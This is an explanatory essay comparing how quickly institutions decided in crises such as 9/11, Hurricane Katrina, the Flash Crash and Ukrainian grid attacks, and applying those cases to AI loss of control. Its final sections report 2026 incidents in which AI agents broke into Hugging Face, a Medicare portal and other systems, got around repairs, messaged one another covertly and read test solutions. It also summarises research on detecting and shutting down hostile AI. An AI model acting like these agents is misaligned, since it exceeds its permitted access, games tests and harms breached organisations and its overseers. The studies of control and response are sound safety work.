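On September 11, 2001, NORAD had nine minutes' notice before the first crash, more than it had for any of the other flights, and it had that much only because controllers in Boston ignored procedure and called the military themselves. When a manager in New York tried to report the second hijacking, she learned that the regional managers were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably the first one, and did not want to be disturbed.

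Officials in Washington were no better coordinated. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a separate conference call, and until at least 10:00 none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the military. The FAA joined the Pentagon's call 48 minutes after it began, and its representative had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people in charge.

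At 9:36 on the morning of September 11, 2001, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93. Thirteen minutes later the FAA's command centre asked headquarters the same question, and an official answered that everybody had "just left the room". Headquarters knew of the hijacking 29 minutes before the crash, but nobody there asked for military help with the flight, according to the Rutgers Law Review's *Special Section* on that day's recordings.

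Bad information made things worse. At 9:21 the FAA told NORAD that American 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still flying towards Washington. NORAD sent fighters from Virginia to intercept it. Their flight plan took them east over the ocean by mistake, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

The 9/11 Commission doubted NORAD officials' later claim that they would have stopped United 93 if its passengers had not fought the hijackers. The aircraft would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, but permission to shoot did not reach NORAD's north-eastern centre until 10:31. Officers there did not pass it on because they were unsure how pilots should act on it.

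### Hurricane Katrina

Officials had days to prepare for Hurricane Katrina, compared with minutes on 11 September, but coordination still failed. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that the storm, which struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, killed more than 1,500 people and left tens of thousands without basic essentials for almost a week. The committee found no lack of information about the storm's strength, the uncertain state of the flood walls or what survivors would need. Officials had rehearsed a very similar disaster in New Orleans in July 2004, but had not finished the follow-up plans.

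VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership* (2006) reports that, according to Congress's auditors, the federal government had not named anyone in advance to lead its response to Hurricane Katrina. The Senate found that the Department of Homeland Security either misunderstood the federal disaster plans or refused to follow them, according to an Associated Press report in the Jackson Free Press. On the day of the storm, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency promised buses to evacuate New Orleans. The first arrived two days later, on Wednesday evening, and some people waited until Saturday.

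The Coast Guard did much better. It moved people and equipment into place before the storm, and its local commanders could start rescues without waiting for orders. It had the same warning of the same hurricane, so its success is good evidence that other agencies were slow because of how they organised themselves.

### Acting on a decision

Even a clear decision can stall for lack of legal authority, money or staff. Legal authority was the problem after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the White House wanted to put Louisiana's National Guard and the regular army under one commander. This required the governor's agreement unless the president overrode her. She refused, and on 3 September, five days after the storm, the president sent about 7,200 regular soldiers who had no power to enforce the law.

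Governments can be slow to fund their response to a crisis, as the United States was with the Zika virus. In February 2016 President Barack Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the virus, which causes severe birth defects. Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September, after mosquitoes had begun spreading it in Florida. In the meantime officials used $589 million, most of it taken from work on Ebola.

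Finding staff takes even longer than finding money. Before Hurricane Katrina, more than 15% of posts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency were vacant, and no order during the storm could have filled them with trained people.

### Grounding every civil aircraft

On the morning of 11 September 2001, some institutions acted quickly while others failed. At 9:25, while FAA executives were still discussing whether to stop takeoffs, the command centre in Virginia stopped them nationwide. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. He ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, but controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft without an accident, and the sky was clear of civil flights shortly after noon.

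The passengers of United 93 also completed a decision cycle quickly. The hijackers took control at 9:28. Passengers phoned their families, learned about the attacks in New York, apparently voted on what to do, and attacked the hijackers at 9:57. They were in one place, needed nobody's permission, and knew they would probably die if they waited. The hijackers crashed the aircraft before it reached its target, making this the only one of the four attacks that anyone stopped.

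### Emergency money in 2008

Governments can also move money quickly if the law already allows it. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, using a power that Congress had given it in 1932 for "unusual and exigent" circumstances. The same day, a large money market fund, which savers had considered as safe as a bank account, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents on the dollar, and investors began to pull their money out of similar funds. By Friday the Treasury had guaranteed these funds with up to $50 billion from a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the currency.

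The $700 billion bank rescue took longer because it needed a new law. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected it on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. Two weeks is very quick for a law of that size, but still several times slower than using an existing power.

Lawmakers thought officials had used public money too freely, so Congress later removed some of the powers that had let them act this quickly. The rescue law barred the Treasury from using the currency fund for such guarantees again, and a 2010 law restricted emergency loans to individual companies. In 2020 Congress had to temporarily restore the power to guarantee money market funds. Officials may therefore enter a crisis without powers they had in the previous one.

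### Nuclear warning in minutes

Nuclear forces decide faster than any other large institution. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take less than 15. Only the president can order a launch, and may have less than ten minutes to decide once officers have assessed the warning and made contact. Crews on duty constantly rehearse their part.

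The same system has produced alarming mistakes:

- On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live computers. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The check took about six minutes.
- On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents produced false reports of hundreds and then thousands of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.
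- On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.
- On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews.

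In each case somebody had time to check a second source or think again. An attacker that could also fake the second source would remove that protection.

### What the fast cases have in common

In most of these cases, someone had received authority in advance, people had rehearsed what to do, and one identifiable person was responsible for the decision. Nuclear forces have all three. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury had old legal powers and a few senior officials willing to use them, and they had practised on a smaller scale in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve helped rescue the bank Bear Stearns.

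Sliney's order fits less neatly. Nobody had rehearsed grounding every aircraft in the country, and his authority to order it was not obvious. But controllers land aircraft every day, so the unprecedented order required only familiar work. Rehearsing the parts of a response may matter more than rehearsing the exact crisis, which is encouraging for anyone preparing for a threat nobody has seen.

Even when one person can decide quickly, the order can be slow to reach the people who must carry it out. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised pilots to shoot down an approaching aircraft in "about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing", according to his chief of staff. The authorisation took at least 16 minutes to reach NORAD's north-eastern centre and never reached the pilots NORAD had sent.

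### Delay as a safeguard

The same slow transmission may have prevented a disaster. At about 10:30 that morning, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised pilots to shoot it down. The aircraft was actually a medical helicopter. Earlier, NORAD had sent fighters after Delta 1989, an airliner that landed safely in Cleveland. Controllers had wrongly suspected it was hijacked because it resembled the first two hijacked aircraft.

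Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother the president during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide. Decades afterwards, Americans learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons at the time, which they might have used against an invasion.

Acting early can also do harm when the threat turns out to be small. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a new influenza that had killed one soldier. About 45 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and about 450 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, many of them because of the vaccine.

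Delay is most valuable before an irreversible action. An aircraft that lands at the wrong airport can take off again the next day, and a government can withdraw a guarantee, but it cannot bring back the passengers of an airliner it has shot down. Governments can therefore delegate reversible decisions in advance at fairly low risk and keep slower procedures for the rest. The choice is harder when only an irreversible action would work and there is no time to check, because starting a war by mistake and losing control to a superintelligence are both irreversible.

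### Planning for an AI out of control

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios and asked what the American government would know and could do at each step. In one, a company uses an AI to speed up its research tenfold, and within days or months the AI surpasses the best human scientists and escapes control.

They found gaps in the earlier steps of the decision cycle. Under the rules of the time, a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test did not have to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why an AI that was good at AI research was a threat. They wrote that within the first 48 hours the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and bring experts together. They recommended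 drills, written plans with agreed triggers, a staffed hotline and inspectors inside AI companies.

This was an exercise on paper, and the researchers chose the scenarios, so the study can identify missing procedures but cannot show how officials would behave. Policy has also changed. President Donald Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rules in January 2025. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to accept outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

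The research institute RAND runs crisis exercises with human players. Rich Girven's team at RAND had run nine scenarios 52 times, with more than 1,400 hours of play, by the time he described the project. One scenario concerned a rogue AI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of it that began in spring 2025.

Each run lasted two hours. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first part, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computers and had begun taking over factories.

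The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to stop it spreading. They could not do both, so working out who was responsible delayed every later step. Participants looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

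Participants also found they had few ways to carry out a decision. They did not know which machines they could shut down or how to reach the companies that owned them. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have infiltrated the telephone and computer networks they needed for coordination. In every run, participants wanted a channel to China set up beforehand. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread that far.

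The participants were knowledgeable, but only 17 of the 50 people in the four runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts, and one group consisted of 11 analysts and one official. Smith and colleagues use the exercises to find out what officials would need, and do not claim to predict what a government would do.

Canada held a similar exercise in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the think tank CIGI spent a day on AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments immediately start preparing for the most difficult scenarios. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could build on the national emergency system it has developed since the early 2000s.

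Gruetzemacher (2026) gives the most detailed recent plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, from deliberate attempts by an AI to escape control. He recommends automatic safeguards for accidents, but wants officials to authorise each step against a hostile AI, because a hostile AI would adapt to whatever they did. The steps start with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then move to shutting down networks and data centres, and finally to cutting the power supply. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had removed the threat, since the AI might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

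The most extreme steps are the hardest to reverse. Gruetzemacher notes that losing electrical power could endanger billions of people, and suggests that stockpiling food and medicine would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. His plan leaves out detection and verification, but he admits some incidents could happen faster than people can decide. Officials would also have to know whether they faced an accident or a hostile AI before choosing between his two kinds of response. RAND's participants could not tell at first who was behind the attack.

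Slow decisions may matter less if the loss of control happens slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that it will emerge gradually and proposes warning signs for officials to monitor. Slow change would give officials more time, but like the commanders in Hawaii, they might see many ambiguous signs and no obvious moment to act.

RAND's exercise does not test whether people could keep up with a superintelligence. Its designers decided in advance that a week would pass and what the AI would do during it, so the AI never reacted to the participants' choices. Participants also learned who was behind the attack from the second briefing, rather than having to find out themselves. Everyone was in the room from the start, whereas on 11 September 2001, getting the right people onto the same call was one of the things that took too long.

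## Defences that worked because they were already in place

Some events end in less time than the shoot-down order of 11 September 2001 took to pass down the chain of command, so only a defence already in place can affect them as they happen. Investigators have reconstructed three such events almost to the second.

| Event | Time available | Standing defence | Who had set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
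| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Less than five minutes | A five-second pause in trading | The futures exchange |
| Tohoku earthquake, 11 March 2011 | 12 to 15 seconds before damaging shaking reached Sendai | Automatic braking of trains | The railway company |
| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | About seven minutes once the collapse accelerated | Relays that disconnect faulty lines | Each power company |

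The pause and the brakes limited the harm. The relays helped to spread it.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-Mini is a contract on the future value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company's computer program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two American market regulators, explains what went wrong. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

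Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

The exchange had built the pause to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next one. If a chain would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, the system stops matching trades for five seconds, but traders can still add, change or cancel orders. The pause that afternoon started automatically, with no decision needed from anyone at the exchange. Duffy (2010) told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause, and rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after it.

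Duffy chaired the company that owned the exchange, so he had a reason to credit its system. SEC and CFTC staff agreed with him, and in their slides (SEC and CFTC, 2010) the rebound starts at the pause. But Duffy also described buyers returning at the lowest price, apparently just before trading stopped, so some of the recovery might have come without the pause.

The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual shares went on falling for minutes. Some traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR. Duffy thought uneven protection had made things worse, because when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since the crash of October 1987, but they did not trip. The Dow Jones index fell just short of 10%, and that late in the day only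 a 20% fall would have halted trading.

Regulators and exchanges then extended the idea:

- Within two weeks the exchanges proposed a pause in any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes, as the SEC (2010) announced. It began in June with companies in the S&P 500.
- In 2013 a system of price bands, which blocks trades too far from the recent price, started to replace those pauses.
- The market-wide breakers now trip when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The futures exchanges use the same three levels, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains.

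Market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that they had worked as intended. The exchanges that ran the breakers also set up the group, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

### Braking before the shaking arrives

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage, and an electrical signal travels faster than both. Japan's railways have used this difference in speed since the 1980s. JR East, which runs the high-speed lines north of Tokyo, reports that it had 97 seismographs along its tracks and coasts by March 2011 (JR East, 2011).

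The Tohoku earthquake began at 14:46:18 on 11 March, about 170 km from Sendai. A seismograph on the island of Kinkazan detected the first tremor about 20 seconds later. The railway's computers used that tremor to estimate the earthquake's strength, but the estimate was too low to stop the trains. At 14:47:03 the shaking on the island passed a fixed threshold of 120 gal, about an eighth of the acceleration of gravity. A simpler rule then cut power to the line, which makes trains brake automatically.

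The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2013) lists ten passenger trains that were moving between stations in the area of strongest shaking, at least six of them at about 270 km/h. All ten stopped without derailing. A test train near Sendai slowed from 72 to 14 km/h before two of its axles left the rails, and nobody was hurt. JR East reported that no train "in service" had derailed, which excluded the test train because it carried no passengers.

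Braking cannot be the whole explanation. The test train lost about 58 km/h in 15 seconds. A train at 270 km/h that slowed at the same rate would still have been travelling at more than 200 km/h after the 12 to 15 seconds of warning that the company claims. The investigators also credited JR East's work on its viaducts, whose weakest columns it had finished strengthening two years earlier.

JR East had made many of these preparations after a 2004 earthquake derailed a train in Niigata. That train was less than 10 km from the epicentre and had slowed only from 204 to about 200 km/h when it derailed. The company then added seismographs, made its trains detect a power cut about a second sooner, and fitted guides that keep derailed wheels close to the track. In 2011 one of these guides pulled the test train's wheels back towards the rail.

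Early warning helps little when the earthquake starts under the line. The brakes also did not prevent another derailment in March 2022. The Nation Thailand's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt* (2022) reports that investigators suspected the second of two shocks had knocked the train off the rails.

### Relays that mistook overload for a fault

A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a power line and disconnects the line within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. Many relays do this by calculating the impedance, which is the voltage divided by the current:

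$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so their ratio, *Z*, falls sharply, and the relay trips when *Z* drops below a limit that engineers have set. Heavy demand can have a similar effect. If the voltage sags by 10% and the current rises by half, *Z* falls to 0.9/1.5, or 60% of its earlier value, even though the line has no fault.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three major lines in northern Ohio touched trees and shut down between 15:05 and 15:42. The local company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not understand what was happening. At 16:05:57 a relay on a fourth line, Sammis–Star, responded to an overload as if it were a fault and disconnected the line. The power shifted to other lines. Layton explains in an engineering course on the blackout that many of those also had impedance relays that reacted to overloads. By 16:13 about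 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

In the 2003 blackout, operators had nearly an hour between the first line failure and the fourth, Sammis–Star. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth failure would have averted the blackout. The area had no equipment to do this automatically. Once Sammis–Star failed, the collapse "would have been difficult or impossible to stop" with the protection then installed, according to the industry reliability council's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

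Each relay protected its own line, roughly as its engineers had designed it to. Nobody had checked how hundreds of them would behave together on an overloaded grid. The relays still prevented most physical damage, so New York City had its power back in little more than a day. Automatic disconnections kept the lights on in most of New England. New rules later required relays on major lines to tolerate 150% of the line's rated load, even at reduced voltage.

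### What a false trigger costs

A five-second pause does traders almost no harm, so an exchange can set it to trigger easily. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought it might be too short if important news broke. Longer halts give people time to think but can also do harm. On 24 August 2015 price limits set off more than 1,200 halts in American shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose shares they could not trade. The futures market had also paused before the opening, yet the largest S&P 500 fund kept falling, from 5.2% to 7.8% below its previous close in five minutes, according to the SEC (2015).

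China's experience was worse. Under a rule introduced in January 2016, its stock exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. As prices neared a limit, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and officials then suspended the rule.

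For trains, a false trigger usually means a delay. In August 2013 Japan's meteorological agency mistook sensor noise for a violent earthquake near Nara, and railways in the region stopped trains for an earthquake that hardly anyone could have felt. The harm from a false trip on a power line depends on what else is failing. Operators normally run the grid so that it can lose any one line without trouble, but a dozen false trips at once can black out a region. Triggers whose errors are nearly harmless one at a time can therefore do serious harm if the same conditions set them all off.

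### Ukraine and an opponent who adapts

The Russian military hackers known as Sandworm studied Ukraine's power grid before attacking it. On 23 December 2015 they took over the controls of three regional power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment for operating substations remotely, so crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. Crews could do this because Ukraine's substations still had working manual controls, which some more automated grids lack.

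A year later Sandworm blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with Industroyer, a program that could send commands to the switches by itself. Analysts at the security firm Dragos concluded in 2019 that the hackers had also tried to disable protective relays at the substation. If Dragos is right, the attack was meant to exploit Ukraine's best defence from the year before, because crews who rushed to restore power by hand, as they had in 2015, would have been reconnecting equipment that had lost its protection. The attempt to disable the relays failed, apparently because of a programming mistake.

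Ukraine's data was another target. Ukrainian law had long required government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, and ministries then copied their records to data centres abroad. Microsoft reported that officials moved many of the central government's most important systems within ten weeks, and that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Microsoft and Amazon both stored the data, so their accounts describe the success of their own services. Much of the copying took place after the invasion began, so the defence was only partly in place beforehand.

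In April 2022 Sandworm tried again to black out part of Ukraine. The Record's *Researchers find new malware variant after stopping attack on Ukrainian energy provider* reports that the hackers had been inside an energy company's network since February at the latest and had scheduled the shutdown for the evening of Friday 8 April. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes their new version of Industroyer, meant for eight high-voltage substations, and their programs to erase the company's computers so that staff could not respond.

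Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped the attack with help from Microsoft and the Slovak security firm ESET, which had analysed the original Industroyer in 2017. The defenders had prepared for this kind of attack, but they also needed a warning. CyberScoop reports that unnamed partners alerted the Ukrainians in the day before the attack was due. The response took hours rather than seconds, and a warning two days later would probably have been useless.

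The public account of this success comes mainly from the people who achieved it. MIT Technology Review obtained an earlier, confidential report by the Ukrainian team, according to which the hackers had briefly switched off nine substations. Officials said that report was preliminary and wrong, and no independent investigation has established which account is correct.

Other attacks succeeded. According to Silicon UK's *Ukraine, ESET Foil Cyberattack On Energy Grid*, a program erased data on hundreds of Ukrainian computers the day before the invasion. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat, including the Ukrainian military. The attack also cut off remote control of thousands of German wind turbines.

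In October 2022, six months after the failed attack, Sandworm caused a blackout during a wave of missile strikes. Mandiant, which investigated, found that the hackers had sent the commands through the power company's own control software, so defenders watching for another Industroyer would have had nothing to recognise. In December 2023, hackers who had been inside the mobile operator Kyivstar for months wiped thousands of its servers, and about 24 million customers lost service, many of them for days.

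It is hard to judge how much credit Ukraine's defences deserve. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2022 that Russian cyberattacks had done little for the invasion after its first weeks. He credited Ukraine and its partners, but also pointed to Russia's limited number of skilled hackers and the weaknesses of its other institutions. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer had argued in 2021 that such operations are slow by nature, because hackers who hurry or aim for larger effects are more likely to be discovered or lose control. The April attack took weeks to prepare, which left time to detect it.

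### Threats that somebody had foreseen

In the cases that went well, engineers had foreseen the kind of event that occurred, though not the particular one. The Chicago exchange knew that stop orders could set one another off, though it did not know that a fund would sell 75,000 contracts on 6 May. A JR East train had derailed in 2004. The same hackers had already cut power in Ukraine twice.

These cases also make standing defences look more reliable than they are, because a search for events decided by a standing defence finds only places that had one. On 1 August 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software that bought and sold millions of shares by mistake. The firm had no automatic control to stop trading when its losses passed a limit. Its staff took about 45 minutes to find the cause, and the firm lost more than $460 million.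 Microsoft had patches ready in time for the worms of 2001 to 2017, but many computer owners never installed them.

Defenders find it harder to foresee the kind of threat when an opponent chooses it, and this is the main reason the pattern may not hold for a superintelligence. After its attack failed in April 2022, Sandworm needed six months to cause a blackout by another method, and Ukraine's engineers had the same six months to prepare.

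## How quickly people noticed and answered the AI incidents of 2026

Sandworm took six months to get around Ukraine's defences. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents got around a repair about a day after the tests resumed. Three days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without OpenAI knowing.

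Most steps of the decision cycle can be dated for that attack and three other incidents of 2026. These dates show how fast people respond to AI that acts on its own, although every model involved was far below superintelligence.

| Incident | Agents acted | Developer noticed | Others heard | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
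| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare data portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | Officials took the portal offline on 15 September |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic paused some tests and training for several weeks |
| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | Staff stopped the run after about two hours |

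Anthropic's case has the fewest known dates. The company announced it two weeks after Hugging Face reported being attacked, and said the breaches had occurred during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had broken into real systems in tests.

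### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several chances the company had to stop its agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another on a server meant for distributing software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. They advised that the test could continue.

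On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day staff investigated, found that someone had gained administrator control, and took the server offline. They closed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents found another way to leave messages and reached the internet again.

OpenAI's staff acted quickly on 5 July, but the people in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Someone had already seen the warning signs, but they were explained away, as happened at Pearl Harbor.

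### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its own summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. About 44% of them fell on Saturday 11 July, or roughly five a minute. A team of people could match that rate for an hour or two, but the agents kept working through the weekend, and hundreds of them shared each discovery as soon as one made it.

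noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator control over several of the company's internal systems at 22:43 UTC that Saturday and took their last action at 14:14 on Monday, after security staff had cut off their access. The agents therefore had that control for about 39 hours. Several monitoring systems had raised alerts over the weekend, but nobody had combined them or given them a high enough priority. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it has changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

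The damage was small. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, obtained some credentials, and read five datasets that seem to have held solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software it distributes.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile OpenAI's agents were breaking into its own research systems and reading 956 stored passwords and other secrets, which set off an alert on 19 July. While cleaning up, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. That was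 how OpenAI learned, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face, that it was the source.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer, and documents tabled in parliament on 23 November show how that time was spent. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

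| Step | Completed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 am | 29 |
| Staff read the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 1.5 |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 4 |

The agent needed about an hour, and the response took 88 days. Services Australia accounted for only about 6% of the delay, although its staff missed the email for a day and a half and did little over a weekend. If the agency had reacted instantly, the response would have been less than six days shorter. The prime minister's office first heard nine days after the email.

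OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it should pass on even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The agent had seen unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records.

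OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The search, which covers tests back to November 2025, was costing it more than $500,000 a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It has continued to turn up old incidents. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported on 16 October that the company had rated two of the latest as critical and had taken months to discover them.

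Other companies may have similar cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The table at the start covers only incidents that somebody eventually found, so the typical time to detection could be much longer.

### Faster detection by September

OpenAI's monitoring had improved by 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The company detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and people took another two hours to intervene. These details, which no court has tested, come from the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

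If they are right, OpenAI had cut detection from weeks to minutes in a single summer, and most of the remaining delay was in deciding and acting. An automatic stop, like the Chicago exchange's five-second pause, would have removed that delay. OpenAI has since said that it added ways to halt dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response team, Inc. Russia (2026) reports. It also denies neglecting safety and argues that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

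California's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. The larger number is not a count of successful attacks.

### Pauses in training

The companies stopped some of their work within days or weeks. By 25 July, five days after it identified its own agents, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 29 July, staff found another version of the model still running. In August the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to its outside cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training.

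After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a new model.

These pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that people can act quickly against AI. Each was reversible, and a single company could order it without asking anyone else. The fast government decisions of 2001 and 2008 had the same advantages. But the pauses all came after an incident, and OpenAI's August pause had ended more than three weeks before the next incident.

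### Defences that held

Some ordinary defences worked. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July, the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes to accept, rejected malicious code. Open-source projects commonly review strangers' code before accepting it, so this protection does not depend on anyone recognising an attack in progress. It would be weaker against a worm like Shai-Hulud, which published its code from trusted developers' accounts.

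Defenders also used AI to respond faster. Hugging Face says AI helped it detect the attack, and AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The first commercial models it tried blocked its requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

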